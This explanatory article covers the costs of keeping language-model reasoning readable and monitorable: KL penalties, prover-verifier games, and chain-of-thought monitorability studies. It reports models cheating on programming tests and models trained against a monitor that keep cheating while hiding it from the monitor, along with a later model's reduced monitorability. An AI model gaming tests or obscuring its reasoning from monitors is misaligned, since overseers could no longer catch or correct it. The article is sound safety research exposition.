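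Strouse and colleagues' measure allows for such an opponent, because it uses the agent's actual policies. Feinting every time reveals the maximum information about the goal, 0.69, so a negative α discourages it. If the agent takes the neutral route whichever goal it has, the route reveals nothing, and even an opponent that knows the agent's policy can't guess the goal better than chance. An agent that feinted half the time and exaggerated the other half, whatever its goal, would also reveal nothing, but it would lose 1 unit of reward every time.

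## What does readable reasoning cost a language model?

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought, also acts step by step. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The simplest kind of training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a garbled chain of thought receives the same reward as a clear one if both lead to the right answer. Developers can also reward clear reasoning, but the model may then answer fewer questions correctly. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the average reward for correct answers falls by 0.2 per question.

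This loss is harder to measure in a language model than in a maze, because nobody can calculate a language model's optimal policy. Researchers instead compare the readable model with one they trained for accuracy alone. A difference in accuracy may be due to the readability requirement, but it may also mean that the readable model was trained badly.

### What counts as readable?

Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program and rewards it if the program passes its tests. A programmer may want to follow the model's reasoning and check that the repair is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They note that in robotics the word refers to inferring an agent's intent from its actions. The two meanings differ because a solution can be easy to check without showing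 why the model chose it.

The developer may also want a monitor, usually a second language model, to detect misbehaviour such as skipping the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The reasoning doesn't have to be readable to everybody. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) points out that a monitor that knows only English will fail if the chain of thought is in French. A monitor that also knows French may do well.

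An observer might instead want to know whether the model is trying to repair the program or only to pass the tests. Reasoning that reveals this goal is legible in the sense used for robots and mazes. This kind of legibility overlaps with monitorability because a monitor can try to predict a model's goal, but monitors also predict other things, such as whether the model used a hint or which theorem it applied. Most measurements of what a model loses by reasoning readably concern reasoning that people can check or monitors can use, so they are only indirect evidence of what it loses by revealing its goal.

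### The KL coefficient

Developers usually begin with a model that already writes readable text, because it learned from human writing, and use reinforcement learning to make it more accurate. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Write π(z) for the probability that the trained model writes solution z to a given problem, and π_ref(z) for the same probability under the starting model, known as the reference model. The divergence is

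KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(z) ln[π(z) / π_ref(z)], summed over all possible solutions z.

It is 0 if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours solutions that the reference model would rarely write. Training then maximises

E[r(z)] − κ KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(z) is the reward for solution z. Papers on language models usually write the coefficient κ as β, although it has a different role from the inverse temperature in an observer model.

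The best policy for this objective has a simple formula, which takes three steps to derive.

1. Write each reward r(z) as κ ln exp(r(z)/κ) and move it inside the logarithm. The objective becomes −κ Σ π(z) ln[π(z) / (π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/κ))].
2. The terms π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/κ) don't add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper distribution, π*(z) = π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/κ) / Z, and turns the objective into κ ln Z − κ KL(π‖π*).
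3. Z doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*.

The softmax rule with exp(βQ) is the special case in which the reference model gives every option equal probability and β = 1/κ. A large β brings a softmax agent close to the optimal policy, whereas a large κ keeps a language model close to its reference model, even if that model is poor at the task.

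A small κ does not necessarily make reasoning unreadable. When two solutions earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the trained model writes them in the same proportion as the reference model. Reasoning becomes less readable when unreadable solutions are correct more often than readable ones. Suppose that on a hard problem the reference model writes a readable correct solution 1% of the time, an unreadable correct one 4%, and a readable wrong one 95%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policies are as follows.

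| κ | Correct solutions | Readable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5% | 96% |
| 1 | 13% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 20% |

κ trades accuracy against readability here, but it does so wastefully, because nearly all the readable solutions it preserves are wrong. A direct reward for readability works much better. If the developer keeps κ at 0.1 and adds 0.5 to the reward for any readable solution, the model writes a readable correct solution 97% of the time, and its overall accuracy is still 99.6%. The 0.5 does the same job as the weight α in legible planning.

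Readable reasoning barely reduces expected reward in this example because a readable correct solution exists and the formula is based on the assumption that training will find it. The reduction can be much larger if the model has no readable way to reach the right answer, or if it writes a readable correct solution so rarely that training never rewards it.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model gives up to produce solutions that people can check. They cite Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which describes three kinds of alignment tax: the performance an AI system loses by being aligned, the effort that alignment takes, and the delay it causes before release.

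To measure the legibility tax, Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They used a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) estimates whether they are correct. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then train the prover in two roles. The prover earns reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that it rates the same way. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solution, which makes it less likely to accept incorrect ones.

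For comparison, the researchers trained another prover for accuracy alone. Its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate at judging this prover's solutions as its training went on. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to judge as the initial model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the initial model, but less accurate than the prover trained for accuracy alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

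Kirchner and colleagues trained every prover in this experiment with a small KL penalty for diverging from the initial model, which had been trained on human-written maths. The penalty did not keep the accuracy-only prover readable. They used a default coefficient, so the experiment doesn't show how much readability a larger one would have preserved, or how much reward would have been lost.

The verifier's computing power also mattered. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of that power led to weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier with as much power as the prover led to accurate solutions, but these were also hard to read. As with robots, the modelled observer has to resemble the actual human observers.

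The accuracy lost by making reasoning readable may be less than 20 points. Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate may be "overly pessimistic" because the model had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it. The helpful prover also lost accuracy at the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. If so, the method caused that part of the loss, not clear writing.

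### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried to remove the legibility tax by training for accuracy and legibility separately. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check, keeping the same final answer. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

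| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy alone | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator hardly affected accuracy because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The 35-point loss in the ordinary game probably overstates the accuracy lost to legibility. Kim and Lee note that their prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of its low score.

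Their solver's KL penalty is weak. They set κ at 0.001, so one unit of divergence lowers the objective only as much as a drop of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. The model can therefore move far from its reference model for a small gain in correct answers.

Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, although they observed that the text became shorter and more structured. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, so a clear translation helps only if the reader can spot the solver's errors. The method reduces the loss of accuracy but requires more computing, because the system has to write a second text, which can be as long as the first.

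A translation also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so the translator can write different reasoning. Such a translation is enough for someone checking a maths solution. A developer who suspects the solver of misbehaving would still need to read the solver's own chain of thought, and the translator doesn't reduce the performance lost by keeping that readable.

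### Keeping to one language

Readability can also mean writing in a single language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that mixed languages in their reasoning during reinforcement learning. The developers tested an extra reward for language consistency on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training continued. With the reward, consistency stayed stable, and the model performed comparably on a maths benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

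The developers considered this loss worthwhile because people prefer the more readable output. A monitor that understands both languages might gain nothing from the change, so the result measures the loss from making reasoning readable to people, not from making it easier to monitor.

### The monitorability tax

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep chains of thought useful for monitoring. The developer might have to release a slightly less capable model, for instance, or spend more on running it. In return, the developer can catch much more misbehaviour. During the training of one of OpenAI's most advanced models, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of instances of two common forms of cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs.

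To keep a model's reasoning readable, a developer has to forgo some improvements. In a separate experiment, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues rewarded a model for passing its tests without triggering a monitor that read its chain of thought. The model cheated less and solved more tasks legitimately than one trained without the monitor. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The researchers therefore suggest that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means giving up some performance.

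As with legible robots, developers should measure the result with an observer that was not used in training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a study of three ways to train models to be easier to monitor, uses one model to judge chains of thought during reinforcement learning and three others to evaluate the result.

A developer who wants to show users the reasoning without unsuitable content doesn't have to polish the chain of thought, because a separate model can write users a summary. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues think it is harder to save computing without changing the chain of thought. Every token costs money, so developers have a reason to shorten the chain of thought or to do more computation per token, and a shorter text leaves a monitor less to read.

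OpenAI studied this cost in December 2025 with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, the researchers changed the model's situation and tested whether a monitor could tell why its behaviour had changed, which comes close to inferring a goal. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

The researchers then trained a family of models, varying the computing power used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, by a factor of a hundred. They gave all the models reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal levels of capability. A developer could often replace a large model that reasoned little with a smaller one that reasoned more. The smaller model was easier to monitor and comparably capable, but it needed more computing power to run.

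Besides that extra computing, the tax includes some lost capability. If the developer had spent the computing on longer reasoning by the large model, that model would have been much harder to monitor but more capable than the small one, by a margin OpenAI describes as small. The exact size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was well off the trend. They also left out the time users would spend waiting, which may matter a lot in a product.

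A developer may be able to do some of the extra computing only for answers that somebody wants to investigate, by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI's researchers asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new chains of thought as well. In results that OpenAI calls preliminary, this improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time.

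### Will developers keep paying?

The case for giving up some reward to keep reasoning readable is strongest if ordinary training leaves reasoning monitorable and the developer only has to avoid damaging it. OpenAI's 2025 study found some evidence that ordinary training does this. In two large training runs, monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning and did not fall much afterwards. OpenAI warned that two runs were limited evidence and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

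*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that gains in monitorability depend strongly on the training data and don't automatically come with gains in capability. It links them to a narrower range of outputs and greater attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the chain of thought to reach an answer.

Developers may also damage monitorability without meaning to. One cause, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), is a reward that does not match what the developer wants. The paper lists several others from earlier research, including reasoning that never appears as text and accidental use of the chain of thought in grading. Even if a developer grades only the final output, that training can affect the chain of thought, because the same model writes both.

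OpenAI's most recent evidence is less encouraging than its 2025 study. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that monitorability decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the more detailed system card calls the decrease "substantial" and says that it holds for most lengths of output.

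OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If those flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, part of the drop could be because the monitors caught less. Conversely, OpenAI noted in 2025 that researchers have fewer cases for measuring monitorability when models misbehave less often.

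The overview shows that monitorability fell, but not how much less capable or more expensive Astra would have been if it had been as easy to monitor as Sol. The overview does mention a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every external use of Astra that involves tools, but this compute is for running the monitors, and OpenAI would need it even if Astra's reasoning were perfectly clear.

OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is still a core goal of its research. Whether a developer can pursue that goal depends partly on its competitors. Leike argued in 2022 that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant alignment taxes, and a company that pays for readable reasoning bears the whole cost while others share the benefit of safer AI.

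Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concerns about the model's looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes each token. The experts were less concerned about the effect on Astra than about the possibility that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If all the leading developers followed such a standard, none of them would lose customers to a rival that had saved money by making its models' reasoning harder to read.
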